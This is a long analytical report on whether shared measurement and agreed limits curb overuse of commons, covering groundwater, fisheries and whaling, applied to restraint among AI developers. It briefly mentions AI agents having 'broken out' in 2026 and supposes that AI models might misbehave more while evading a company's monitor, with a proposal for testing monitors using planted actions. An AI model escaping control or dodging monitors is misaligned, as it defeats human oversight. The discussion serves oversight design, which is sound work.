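They found no general recovery. Across 1,565 official observation wells, the water level before the monsoon fluctuated with rainfall and fell by an average of about 0.2 metres a year between 2000 and 2017. Pumping in the five districts grew rapidly during the 1990s and levelled off from about 2002, shortly before the project began. The review suggests that pumping may then have declined slightly because of poor rain, since dry wells yield less water.

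The results for the project's own units were not much better. Garduño and colleagues, in a 2009 World Bank case study, found that pumping fell in 24 of the 63 units between 2005 and 2008. Das and Burke, writing for FAO in 2013, found that it fell by 20% or more in 17 units between 2006 and 2011, which the review attributes to above-average rain. In 2011, 56 of the 63 units were still outside the official safe category, meaning farmers pumped more than 70% of what the rain replaced. In 2014, Sravanthi and colleagues studied farms in five villages in Nalgonda district and found no significant difference in groundwater use between project and non-project areas.

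Reddy and colleagues conclude that the project may have reduced pumping and slowed the fall of the water table, but that the effect was at best limited or localised. They are much more positive about what farmers learned. Project villages understood the idea of sustainable use earlier than other villages, adopted more efficient irrigation, and got more crops and income from their water, but they did not reduce the total they used. *Can participatory groundwater management enhance drought resilience?* (2020), a World Bank paper by two of the same authors, reached much the same conclusion.

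### Weighing the two readings

The optimists and the pessimists disagree less about the figures than about how to interpret them. The World Bank treated its figure of 42%, about 25 units, as cause for celebration, while the review says that pumping fell "only" in 24. These may well be the same data, since the years overlap, the counts nearly match and Garduño helped to write the World Bank's report. Van Steenbergen also co-authored Garduño's study. The favourable evaluations are therefore less independent than they look, and all of them relied partly on the project's own records.

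The World Bank's figures do show a downward trend in pumping. If pumping in each unit had varied at random around a steady level, about 17% of the units would have shown two falls in a row over three years, and another 17% two rises. The actual shares were 42% and 7%. But the units shared the same weather, and the monsoons were fairly good from 2006 to 2008. Farmers need less irrigation when it rains, so a run of wet years could produce such a trend even if the project had no effect.

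Project farmers planted much less rice while the rest of the state planted more. Rain cannot easily explain this difference, which is probably the best evidence that the project mattered. It isn't conclusive, because the state includes large areas with canals and is a poor comparison for seven dry districts. Prices also favoured some of the new crops, and the government was subsidising drip irrigation and sprinklers.

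Some of the evidence against the project is weaker than it first appears. The project covered less than a tenth of the farmland outside the canal areas, where the official wells were. Even if it had completely stopped the decline in its own area, the average fall across the districts would only have gone from 0.20 metres a year to about 0.18, a difference too small to notice. The count of 56 unsafe units is also a poor measure of change, because a unit that cut its pumping from 120% of recharge to 80% would still be on the list. The figures of 24 and 17 units do not show that the effect faded, because one counts any fall and the other counts only large ones.

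The 2014 farm study rightly compared pumping inside and outside the project, but five villages are too few to rule out a modest difference, especially if neighbours had copied the project's methods. None of the evaluations reports how pumping changed over time in both project villages and similar villages outside, so the project's effect can't be separated from that of rainfall.

Evaluator bias does not explain the disagreement either. The review counts the enthusiastic World Bank study as independent, and Das and Burke, whose results were much less encouraging, as parties to the project. The project probably did change what many farmers grew, and it may have reduced dry-season pumping in some basins for a few years. There is no good evidence that it reduced pumping widely or for long.

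### Who took part and what lasted

The project worked only with people who had wells, and fewer than half the farmers in the region had one. Poorer farmers with wells tended to have shallow ones, which dried up first. State and central governments paid 75% to 90% of the cost of drip irrigation and sprinklers, but only large farmers could afford the rest. Farmers without wells gained little from the project and had little reason to help with shared work such as harvesting rainwater. FAO's evaluators also worried that landless labourers might lose work, because some of the new methods needed fewer workers.

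They thought this narrow membership also helped, though, because a fairly uniform group with something to lose could develop a complicated method together, which might have been impossible among people with more varied interests. Frontier developers are also a small group with broadly similar interests, so they might easily agree on measurements, but the people left out would again be those with the least protection.

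FAO expected the farmers' institutions to last, with some reason. All 63 basin networks had become legal bodies, and some villages had begun selling their data. These villages had a list of prices for different customers and refused to sell to some, such as soft-drink companies. When the first phase of funding ran out in 2009, the networks kept up some monitoring and budgeting at a low level. By the 2021 review, farmers in some villages were still planning crops informally from what they had learned, but without collecting new data. Reddy and colleagues found that peer pressure from convinced farmers had not worked after the project ended because no rules backed it.

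They also found the farmers' measurements too poor to use in their review. Rough figures may be good enough for a farmer choosing between rice and black gram, but an outsider needs better ones to tell whether the village has cut its pumping. The same is likely true of an AI developer's internal metrics, which can be good enough to guide its own researchers but of little use to a rival looking for proof of restraint.

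### Villages that added rules

Elsewhere in Andhra Pradesh, some villages combined measurement with limits. MC Thanda, a village of 90 families, received twelve shared borewells under the original Dutch scheme. Its farmers soon began to worry about overuse, learned to measure the water table, and then banned growing rice and sugar cane with borewell water, drilling new borewells, and having any borewell deeper than 200 feet. Van Steenbergen reports that they kept to these rules without outside support. He attributes this to the village's equality, since almost everyone had land, and to its shared ownership of the electrical transformer, which gave the committee a say over who could connect a pump.

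Four other villages agreed to share wells between owners and non-owners and to grow less thirsty crops. Their water use fell, but they still took more than the rain replaced. In Chellapur, where five farmers linked their wells by pipeline under a similar scheme, pumping fell from 600 hours to 500 in a year and nobody drilled a new well for two years, while neighbouring areas drilled more. Reddy and colleagues found that such rules clearly helped to stop new borewells, and that more of the benefit reached small farmers.

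These are small cases, and charities put a lot of effort into most of them. The farmers in Chellapur were also related to each other. When organisers took the idea to fifteen more villages, eight were unsuitable or uninterested, sometimes because a single farmer would not accept a ten-year ban on new wells. Some of the villages with rules were therefore unusually willing to cooperate, which makes it hard to say how much the rules achieved on their own.

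Governments have mostly expanded the monitoring. In 2015 the state and FAO began a one-year pilot through elected village councils. *Groundwater Governance in Andhra Pradesh* (Global Issues, 2016) describes its funding as very limited. A drought programme costing $151.9 million followed in 2017 in five of the original districts, and in 2020 the national government began an $860 million programme of community groundwater management in seven states. While both programmes were under way, Reddy and colleagues argued that knowledge was necessary but not sufficient, and that governments should add incentives and communities should make their own rules.

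### The route to restraint that the project tested

The project mainly tested whether people hold back when measurements show a danger to themselves. Some farmers apparently did, but they had an unusually strong reason, because a farmer who planted too much could lose his own crop within months. An AI developer is in a similar position only when its model threatens the company with serious and immediate damage. OpenAI's pause after its agents broke out in July 2026 may be an example. A developer has a much weaker private reason to stop if its model mainly endangers other people, or if the harm is several years away.

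The project barely tested whether farmers use less water when they know that others are doing so. The village boards listed rainfall, water levels and the overall water budget, but not how much each farmer pumped, and the project could not hold farmers to the crops they had announced. These gaps also made it a weak test of public pressure.

Nobody in the project had promised to act if the water budget forecast a shortage, so the project did not test an agreed limit. Its disappointing results are therefore evidence against relying on publication alone, as Anthropic did with its September figures, but not against Pachocki's common limits. MC Thanda is closer to what he has in mind, except that its farmers could cut off a neighbour's electricity.

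## Field trials and laboratory games on monitoring

Evaluators can't tell how much the Andhra Pradesh project reduced pumping, because they can't separate its effect from those of rain, prices and subsidies. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random which communities measure their resource and which carry on as before. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues pooled the results of six such trials in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*. Other researchers have had students and farmers play games about shared resources, which let the researchers change one rule at a time.

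### Six randomised trials

The trials covered 747 communities, of which 400 received a monitoring programme. Purohit, in *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*, a summary for the research network that coordinated the trials, describes the sites:

| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with and without monitoring | Main measure of the resource |
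|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 80 and 40 | Electricity used by wells |
| China | Urban surface water | Pollution | 80 and 80 | Pollutants in the water |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 81 and 80 | Electricity used by wells, water quality |
| Liberia | Forest | Cutting by residents | 60 and 60 | Deforestation |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 and 37 | Deforestation |
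| Uganda | Forest | Cutting by residents | 60 and 50 | Deforestation, forest quality |

Charities and governments helped set up the programmes. They trained and paid local people to check the resource for at least a year, and shared the findings with residents through fliers, posters or meetings. They also held workshops to introduce the idea in every country except China. In most of the countries, a body that managed the resource received the findings too.

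In five of the six countries, at least 80% of the communities kept monitoring in every quarter of the year. Across all six, monitoring significantly reduced use of the resource, and people became better informed about it and more satisfied with it. Slough and colleagues call these effects modest. The largest reductions came where overuse was worst. Monitoring had no consistent effect on people's willingness to protect the resource. This willingness rose in Liberia and fell in Peru.

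These results answer the objection to Ostrom's case studies that trust may come before monitoring. Assigning monitoring by lot spreads trusting and distrustful communities, and wet and dry ones, roughly evenly across the two groups. A difference between them that is too large to be chance must then come from the programme. However, random assignment doesn't show which part of the programme worked, because the workshops, payments, meetings and measurements all arrived together.

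The evidence from single countries is weaker than the pooled result. In Costa Rica, according to WUR, a Dutch university, the effects were in the expected direction but imprecise, though the programme still looked at least as cost-effective as one that encouraged households to install water-saving devices. The trial also randomised only among communities that had expressed interest, so it can't show what monitoring does in a community that doesn't want it. That limitation matters for AI, where others may most need to see the figures of the developer least willing to share them.

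### Displaced cutting in Uganda

The Ugandan trial complements the Andhra Pradesh project because the villages already had rules. They had clear forest boundaries, a ban on felling whole trees, and penalties ranging from scoldings to imprisonment, but no monitoring by their own members. *Can community monitoring save the commons?* (Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink, 2021) describes how six paid residents in each village walked set paths into the forest every month, recorded cut trees, grazing and charcoal-making, and presented the results at a village meeting.

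In villages with monitoring, 74% of households said that somebody had measured the forest, compared with 28% elsewhere, and attendance at meetings about the forest was 49%, compared with 37%. But monitoring had no statistically significant effect on overall forest use, and the estimated effects were smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation.

Satellite images suggest why. Villages with monitoring lost 0.2% of the forest near the monitored paths, compared with 0.4% in villages without monitoring, a difference of about 450 square metres per village. But they lost about 12,600 square metres more than the other villages in less closely watched forest nearby and in forest beside neighbouring villages, 28 times the area saved near the paths.

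Eisenbarth and colleagues tentatively conclude that villagers moved at least some of their cutting because they feared being caught. They are right to be cautious, because the reduction in losses near the paths disappears under some statistical corrections. But the researchers had planned in advance to look for displacement, so the larger losses elsewhere are harder to dismiss. If they had measured only along the paths, they would probably have reported a small success.

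Displacement is also evidence of why people hold back. Villagers who had come to believe that the forest needed rest would have cut less everywhere, while those who feared a fine had reason to cut less only where someone was watching. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining loss would push developers into reinforcement learning, which would be the second kind of behaviour. Developers who publish one measure as evidence of restraint should therefore also publish measures of whatever they could switch to. Some of the activity may also move to companies that publish nothing.

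### Low uptake in Ceará

The Brazilian trial ran into trouble much earlier. Researchers offered groundwater monitoring to 80 communities in Ceará, a state in the dry north-east. Few took it up, and the rate fell further over the year. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* (2021) reports that communities were less likely to monitor if their leaders or residents found it hard to coordinate, if the wells were hard to reach, or if people had other sources of water. Communities whose supply varied little were also less likely to monitor, presumably because readings that hardly change aren't worth much effort. Purohit adds that the local partner organisations had a weak field presence and that the instruments were unusable in some communities.

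The researchers looked for these reasons after seeing the low uptake, so they are plausible but untested explanations. The low uptake could also help explain why the trial found no benefit. If monitoring cuts pumping by 10% in communities that do it, and three in ten do it, average pumping across all the communities that received the offer falls by only 3%, which researchers could easily miss. *Researchers tap into how we might better manage water* (2021), a Washington State University article, says that low uptake contributed to the null findings.

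The programme was also deliberately cheap. WSU notes that the few successful examples of groundwater monitoring had support from charities and significant investment over many years. The same researchers later asked rural residents of Ceará to judge hypothetical ways of managing groundwater (Cooperman, McLarty and Seim, 2022, *Drivers of successful common-pool resource management*). Residents expected community discussion, rules and penalties to be most effective at getting individuals to save water, and monitoring and social sanctions to be most effective for managing the resource collectively. These are opinions about hypothetical schemes, but they come from people who knew their neighbours.

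Frontier developers have few of Ceará's practical problems, since they already have to measure their models to train them. Ceará's coordination problem is closer to their own, because they would need to agree on a common test and keep reporting results in months when the results were embarrassing.

### Talk and penalties in the laboratory

The field trials combined information with meetings and patrols. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) separated some of these elements by comparing groups that could talk, groups that could penalise each other, and groups that could do both.

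In the main version of their game, each of eight players received 25 tokens a round and divided them between a safe investment with a fixed return and a shared pool. The return on each token in the pool fell as the group put in more, so players could overuse the pool as farmers can overuse an aquifer. Everyone learned the group's total after each round, so even the simplest version had a form of shared measurement. In versions with penalties, players could pay a fee to fine another player. The table shows the share of the maximum possible gain from the pool that groups obtained, before and after subtracting fees and fines.

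| Condition | Yield | Yield after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk or penalties | 21% | – |
| One discussion | 55% | – |
| Repeated discussion | 73% | – |
| Penalties without talk | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, with penalties available | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, after which the group chose to have penalties | 93% | 90% |

Seeing the total did not lead players to restrain themselves. Purely self-interested players should have reached 39%, and the groups that neither talked nor punished did considerably worse than that. A single discussion more than doubled the yield, although nothing bound players to what they said. With penalties but no discussion, players spent so much on fining each other that they ended up with less than they would have had without penalties.

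The 93% may slightly overstate the effect of penalties, because groups that choose to have them could be more cooperative to begin with. Later work also casts doubt on how much penalties add. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, Cason and Gangadharan (2016) ran a similar comparison with different payoffs and found that fines by other players raised neither cooperation nor the yield, whether or not the players could talk. Talking worked much better than fines. This is a problem for AI developers, because competition law may restrict the conversations in which rivals could agree to hold back.

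It may also matter whether people share information by choice. *Contrasting effects of information sharing on common-pool resource extraction behavior* (Dubois, Farolfi and colleagues, 2020) compared a compulsory system with two voluntary ones, and found that voluntary sharing could lead players to take less of the shared resource than compulsory sharing did. Perhaps choosing to reveal something also signals good faith. If so, the loss curve that OpenAI published unprompted could be a stronger signal than the same curve in a regulatory filing, though a rival might equally take it for advertising.

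### Games with a known or unknown threshold

Unlike those games, the one in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) included a disaster, and the experiment varied how much the players knew about the threshold that would trigger it. Barrett and Dannenberg divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten and did not tell them that the game was meant to represent climate change.

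Each student started with €31 and could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten players, whoever had bought it. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15 in a simulated disaster.

Each player in the game first proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, knowing that neither was binding. After seeing everyone's proposals and pledges, the players decided how many chips to buy.

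If all ten players buy 15 chips, each spends €6, receives €7.50 and finishes with €32.50. A player who buys nothing while the other nine buy 15 each saves €6 but triggers the disaster and loses €15. Keeping the promise is therefore the best choice for anyone who expects the others to keep theirs, as in an assurance game.

In another version of the experiment, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and was set by spinning a wheel after the players had paid. The disaster and the average threshold were unchanged, but the uncertainty made the game a prisoner's dilemma. The group now needed 200 chips to be safe. Above 100, each chip reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each player. Adding the usual €0.05, a chip that cost €1 returned €0.20 to its buyer but €2 to the group. If the nine others bought 20 chips each, a player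 who bought only the ten cheap ones raised the chance of disaster from zero to 10%, but his expected payoff rose from €30 to €38.

Barrett and Dannenberg also ran versions in which the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20. Ten groups played each version:

| What was uncertain | Average proposed target | Average pledge per player | Average number of chips bought by the group | Groups that avoided disaster |
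|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 14.7 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 14.4 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 15.8 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 15.5 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When players knew the threshold, 98% of them bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. Each of the two failures came from a single player who bought far fewer than pledged. When players did not know the threshold, they proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more, but bought only about half of what they had pledged. Some said they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute. A developer reading a rival's published commitment should keep in mind that the students' higher pledges were less reliable.

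Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation. Developers may therefore not need to agree on exactly how bad an AI disaster would be, as long as they all expect it to be bad enough for themselves, but they do need a good idea of where disaster begins.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, a follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg, examines how precisely players need to know the threshold. Their theory predicts that players will cooperate when the uncertainty is below a certain level and fail to cooperate when it is above it, and the players' behaviour strongly supported this. With the payoffs above, that level is a range of about 16 chips. The last chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 directly, so it must reduce a player's expected loss by €0.95, which means lowering the probability of a €15 disaster by about 6.3 percentage points.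 That is possible only if the range is less than 16 chips wide. Knowing that the threshold lay between 143 and 157 would therefore be enough to sustain cooperation, but knowing that it lay between 140 and 160 would not.

Better information can have little or no effect on behaviour until it is very precise. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports an experiment with repeated rounds, in which some groups received an unexpected warning partway through. A warning that located the threshold to within 10% raised contributions to about the level of groups that knew the threshold from the start, while one accurate to within 30% had little effect.

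Nobody knows the danger level on the loss curve even that well, and Pachocki's range is a forecast of new capabilities, not of disaster. Developers could agree on an exact limit, such as 0.70, but a developer that went slightly past it, to 0.699, would know that this would not set off a catastrophe. The students who knew the threshold kept their promises because they feared the disaster, and that fear can't hold a developer to a number that developers picked themselves.

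Larsen and colleagues may well be right that any limit near today's models would do for now, but the experiments suggest that companies would need some other reason to keep to it. Barrett and Dannenberg reached a similar conclusion about climate treaties and recommended changing the incentives directly, citing the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it.

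Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, had 256 Colombian fishers play a game about a shared resource. Unlike the students in Magdeburg, the fishers who faced thresholds still cooperated on average. People who live from a resource may have learned habits of caution that students lack. But most of the other evidence agrees with Barrett and Dannenberg's finding that groups that don't know a threshold contribute too little or take too much, according to the survey of earlier experiments in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*. Studies disagree on whether it helps to tell players the odds, and AI developers have no agreed odds to consult.

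### Groundwater games with farmers

Meinzen-Dick, Janssen and colleagues (2018), in *Playing games to save water*, took a simpler game to villages in Anantapur, a dry district of Andhra Pradesh. Groups of five men or five women shared 50 units of groundwater. In each round, each player secretly chose between a crop that used one unit of water and earned two units of money, and a crop that used three and earned five. A facilitator announced the total water use, moved the water level on a large poster and added five units for rain. The level stayed the same if everyone grew the first crop, but the game ended in four rounds if everyone grew the second.

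The groups played up to ten rounds in silence, then up to ten more with a minute of conversation before each choice. In 2013 the conversation made no significant difference. When the researchers returned in 2014, they wrote the water level and each round's use in a table that everyone could see, and they charged players for replacement drinking water when the level fell too far. This time, the odds that a player chose the crop that needed more water were about a quarter lower in rounds with conversation.

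Players often pointed to the table as they discussed when to cut back, so a shared record may have made the talk useful. That would support the idea of shared measurement, but the evidence is suggestive at best. Many of the villages' residents had seen the game before, the drinking-water charge was also new, and the rounds with conversation always came after the silent ones, when players had more practice. A few players also broke their promises. Several farmers said that one person in five ignoring the agreement was enough to ruin it, and the game gave them no way to find out who it was or do anything about it.

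The researchers then looked at what the villages did outside the game. Of the 12 villages where one of the charities had run games, six adopted rules on groundwater and eight set up registers of their water sources. Of the 78 other villages in the same charity's programme, 26 adopted rules and 28 set up registers. The paper describes both differences as highly significant, but the counts do not seem to support this. With only 12 game villages, a gap as large as the one in rules would occur by chance about one time in four. The result for registers is somewhat stronger.

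*Effectiveness of games for experiential learning and collaborative governance of groundwater* (Falk, Meinzen-Dick and colleagues, 2025) has since evaluated the approach in a much larger trial, using a package of games, village discussions and crop water budgets in 472 Indian communities. Communities that received the package were significantly more likely to introduce or change rules on water. Participants who farmed after the rainy season reported planting significantly smaller plots than farmers elsewhere. This is probably the best evidence that such exercises can change real behaviour, though it relies on farmers' own reports, and a smaller plot doesn't always mean less pumping.

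The package did not measurably change what people knew or which norms they held, although Falk and colleagues had expected better understanding to come first and lead to new behaviour. The Andhra Pradesh project had roughly the opposite outcome, with a lot of learning but little lasting change in water use. Perhaps the games and discussions gave farmers an occasion to make rules, which they could do without learning anything new about aquifers.

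Zaman, Jeuland and colleagues (2026), in *From position to payoff*, tested quotas and audits in a game with sixty rice farmers in northern Bangladesh. In groups of five, the farmers took turns drawing water from a shared pump for 30 rounds. They played ten rounds without a quota, ten with quotas based on their crops, and ten with rotating turns, audits and penalties. The quotas eliminated over-extraction, but farmers at the back of the queue still ran short, and they lost about two tokens for each place further back. Audits improved compliance and steadied farmers' earnings after a shortage. Farmers responded very little to what their peers had done in earlier rounds. Every group played under the rules in the same order, so some of the improvement could have come from practice, although Zaman and colleagues found little sign of learning within each set of rules.

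### From villages and laboratories to AI companies

The stakes in the games were small. Barrett and Dannenberg's students could lose at most €20 to the disaster, and the researchers set aside money so that nobody would leave with a net loss. Meinzen-Dick and colleagues found that paying players according to their results made no difference to their choices, even though a good result was worth more than a day's wage. This suggests that small sums don't distort the games much. It is weak evidence of how a company would act if it thought its survival depended on its next model.

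Students and farmers also decide as individuals, whereas an AI company has investors, lawyers and a board. Such a company might be more calculating than a villager who will see his neighbours the next day.

A more serious limitation is that the six field trials lasted only 12 to 15 months, with outside organisations paying the monitors. Andhra Pradesh's experience suggests that much of the measuring stops when the funding ends. Frontier developers can easily pay for their own monitoring, but they could then choose what to measure and misreport what they find. In the trials, outsiders chose what the villagers would measure and trained them to do it. In the threshold and groundwater games, a computer or a facilitator reported the totals, so players could not falsify them. The results therefore show how people respond to figures they have good reason to believe.

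These games also didn't reward players for getting ahead of each other. A farmer who took more water earned more that round, but he did not win the other farmers' land. The experiments therefore can't test the race models' prediction that two developers will both cut corners if they discover they are close. They may also overstate how much talking would help such developers cooperate, because a promise is harder to keep when the first to break it could take the whole market.

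## Shared data that did not stop overuse

Outside trials and laboratories, people have shared data about a resource for decades and still overused it. Irrigators on the US High Plains had accurate data, but managers of the cod fishery off Newfoundland worked from estimates that were too high, and the Soviet government falsified its whaling reports.

### Accurate data without a limit

The High Plains aquifer, most of which is known as the Ogallala, lies under 174,000 square miles of farming country in eight states. According to NGWA's *USGS publishes High Plains aquifer report* (2024), the US Geological Survey (USGS), a federal science agency, has compiled the aquifer's water levels since 1987. The latest figures come from more than 8,000 wells, generally measured in winter or early spring, when the irrigation pumps are off and water levels have had time to recover. The agency reports the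 results to Congress and the public every two years, according to USGS's *High Plains Water-Level Monitoring Study*.

The reports describe a slow, steady loss of water. The table combines figures from USGS, *Water-level and storage changes in the High Plains aquifer* (McGuire, 2013), and *Water-level and recoverable water in storage changes, High Plains Aquifer* (McGuire and Strauch, 2024).

| Year | Average fall in water level since about 1950 | Water lost since about 1950 |
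|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 14.2 feet | 246 million acre-feet |
| 2015 | 15.8 feet | 273.2 million acre-feet |
| 2019 | 16.5 feet | 286.4 million acre-feet |

By 2019 the aquifer had lost about 9% of its recoverable water, but the change varied widely from place to place. By 2015 the water level had dropped 234 feet in one well and risen 84 feet in another. Within 20 to 30 years, parts of the southern and central High Plains may have too little water left for irrigation.

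Kansas irrigators also report to the state each year how much each well pumped and which crops it watered, and researchers can follow individual wells in the state's database back to 2003. Kansas therefore tracked both the resource and its users, as Cox and colleagues recommended for a commons.

But USGS reports don't require anyone to pump less. A farmer who reads that the aquifer is falling also knows that a neighbour may pump any water he saves. Unlike the farmers in Andhra Pradesh, he doesn't risk losing a crop within months. The High Plains case supports the World Bank's doubt that information alone would work on a very large aquifer.

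### Sheridan 6

In 2012 Kansas passed a law that let local groundwater districts propose their own conservation plans, which the state's chief engineer could make binding. Irrigators in Sheridan 6, a part of north-west Kansas where the water table was falling especially fast, used the law at once. There were roughly 60 of them, according to Circle of Blue's *Kansas Farmers Cut Ogallala Water Use and Still Make Money*. They allowed themselves 55 inches of water per eligible acre over the five years from 2013, about 20% less than they had used before. Each well had a meter, and the maximum fine was $1,000 a day.

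*The Impacts of a Local Enhanced Management Area on Groundwater Use* (Lambert, Golden and colleagues, 2025) compared 169 wells inside the area with 199 wells up to three miles outside it. Pumping in the two groups followed similar trends before 2013.

| Period | Sheridan 6: total pumped | Sheridan 6: inches per acre | Neighbours: total pumped | Neighbours: inches per acre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 126,200 acre-feet | 64 | 120,231 acre-feet | 58 |
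| 2013–2017 | 85,361 acre-feet | 43 | 113,924 acre-feet | 55 |
| 2018–2022 | 88,674 acre-feet | 45 | 110,593 acre-feet | 53 |

In the first five years of the agreement, pumping fell by 32% in Sheridan 6 and by 5% among the neighbours. After adjusting for rainfall, crops and lasting differences between wells, Lambert and colleagues estimated the effect at 24%. The neighbours filed the same annual returns and could read the same federal reports, so this is an unusually good test of the effect of adding a limit to sound data. The test is imperfect because the irrigators in Sheridan 6 chose their limit and may have been more willing than their neighbours to cut back.

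The irrigators used a quarter less water than the limit allowed. Lambert and colleagues suggest that some saved too much at first because they feared strict enforcement, and that many soon learned to water less without losing money. A cautious farmer would be unlikely to try this alone, since he would risk a poor harvest and his neighbours could pump the water he saved. The limit may therefore have worked partly by getting everyone to water less at the same time.

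Bill Golden, an economist at Kansas State University, had predicted that the farmers would lose income. He told K-State Research and Extension (2023) that they had not, because they became more efficient, for example by monitoring soil moisture and making better use of rain. Golden also co-wrote the 2025 study, which could not estimate profits but found that pumping costs fell by an average of $5.48 an acre. The farmers' votes are perhaps better evidence, since they chose to stay at 55 inches when the agreement came up for renewal, although they could have had 66.

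The estimated effect fell to 12% for 2018–2022, with no reduction relative to the neighbours in the last two years. Lambert and colleagues think this is largely because the neighbours adopted a limit in 2018 and farmers in Sheridan 6 could carry over unused water from the first five years. The neighbours' limit can't explain all of the drop in the effect, because it allowed them 76 inches over five years when they had been using 55. Their total pumping fell by only 3%, while pumping in Sheridan 6 rose by 4%.

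The Kansas Geological Survey found that the agreement still cut the aquifer's rate of decline by two thirds in its first five years. The water table now falls by roughly half a foot a year and sometimes rises, according to Circle of Blue's *Kansas Farmers Dramatically and Profitably Pare Water for Irrigation*, and the farmers have extended the agreement to 2027. Lambert and colleagues estimate that the level would hold steady if the farmers pumped about 15,500 acre-feet a year. They pumped about 17,700 a year in 2018–2022, and the limit allows 22,800. As in the Los Angeles basins, users agreed to a cut they could bear, which was smaller than the one needed to stabilize the aquifer.

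### Northern cod

Canada closed the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador on July 2, 1992. Ivashchenko and Clapham report in *Too Much Is Never Enough* that the weight of cod off eastern Canada had fallen to about a hundredth of its earlier level over the previous thirty years.

Unlike most irrigators on the High Plains, the cod fleet had a limit based on regular measurements. Government scientists estimated the size of the stock, and the fisheries minister set a quota meant to be a modest share of it. In the 1980s the estimates were much too high. One reason was that the scientists relied partly on the catch rates of commercial trawlers, and a trawler's catch rate can stay high while the stock collapses.

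Suppose cod gather in 100 dense shoals, and a trawler working a shoal catches ten tonnes an hour. After the fleet has fished out 80 shoals, a skipper with sonar can still find one of the other 20 and catch ten tonnes an hour. Anyone who uses the catch rate to measure abundance will conclude that the stock is healthy, although four fifths of it is gone. The rate drops only when skippers have to search for a long time, and by then few fish are left. Better nets and sonar can hide the decline for longer.

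A research ship that trawls at randomly chosen places would find fish only a fifth as often as before, so its figures would give an earlier warning than the fleet's. They would also be much more erratic, because most hauls would be nearly empty and a few would be huge. That makes the fleet's smoother figures tempting to trust. Newfoundland's inshore fishers, who set their gear near the coast and could not follow the shoals, did complain of poor catches during the 1980s.

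An error in the stock estimate causes an error in the quota. If the rule is to catch a fifth of the stock and the estimate is twice the true figure, the fleet will take two fifths of the fish while following the rule.

The estimate was bad, and ministers also set quotas above the advice they received. For 1989, after the scientists had sharply reduced their estimate, their usual rule implied a catch of about 125,000 tonnes, but the minister allowed 235,000. A deep cut would have caused great hardship in Newfoundland, where most people in the fishery had few other ways to earn a living. Probe International's *Unnatural Disaster* (2000), an advocacy group's attack on the politics of the fishery, notes that 83% of the province's fishermen had not finished secondary school. Chisholm, in a student report for Memorial University of Newfoundland, argues that weak science made it easier for the government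 to pursue economic and political policies that led to overfishing. A minister can more easily defend a high quota if last year's estimate was also high and this year's is uncertain.

*The Collapse of the Northern Cod Fishery* reports that some officials and their defenders blamed nature instead, suggesting that the water temperature had suddenly changed. The evidence points more strongly to fishing. In *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman studied six Canadian cod populations that had collapsed by 1993. They found no sign that unusually few young fish had been joining these stocks, and calculated that their analysis would almost certainly have detected an overall drop of 20%.

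AI developers could easily make the trawlers' mistake. If a company's monitoring software catches the same number of harmful actions each month, its models may be behaving as well as before, or they may be misbehaving more often and getting better at avoiding the monitor. The company can't tell which from the count alone. An outside team could fill the research ship's role by planting harmful actions at random and measuring what share the monitor catches.

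### Soviet whaling

The cod scientists were wrong, but nobody has shown that they were dishonest. Soviet whaling officials knew the true figures and reported false ones for decades.

Fifteen countries, including the Soviet Union, signed a whaling convention in 1946. It created the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which set catch limits, protected some species and banned killing whales below a certain length. Whalers had to report the number, species, sex, length and location of the whales they caught. No independent inspector checked these reports until 1972.

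Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and left 178,726 of them, a third of the total, out of their reports. The fraud was much worse for some species than for others:

| Species and ocean | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback, Antarctic | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right, Antarctic | 4 | 3,368 |
| Sperm, Antarctic | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Fin, Antarctic | 52,931 | 44,960 |
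| Right, North Pacific | 11 | 681 |

The fin whale figures are too high because officials also invented legal catches. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell explain in *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* that such over-reporting helped hide the whales crews killed illegally.

State planners set production targets for the fleets without considering how many whales were left. Crews that met their target earned a bonus of 25% to 60% of their salary, and planners often made one year's catch the next year's target. When inspectors on one fleet tried to enforce the rules in 1968, catches fell so far that the ministry told the inspectors to help meet the target instead.

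The false reports also led the IWC to a bad decision, and it might have done less harm with no Soviet data. In the North Pacific, Soviet crews killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reported many of them as males. Other members concluded that whalers were killing too many males, so the IWC lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage whalers to take the smaller females. The Soviet fleets had already depleted those females.

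### How the fraud came to light

There were early clues that the Soviet Union's catch reports were wrong. In 1962 it reported recovering two numbered tags, one from a sperm whale and one from a fin whale, but scientists had fired both into humpbacks. Three years later the Australian biologist Graeme Chittleborough cited the tags in a paper showing that humpbacks were dying much faster than the reported catches could explain. Clapham and Ivashchenko write in *A Whale of a Deception* that nobody at the IWC followed this up. A committee of experts appointed by the IWC found the Soviet figures so erratic that it left most of them out of its analysis.

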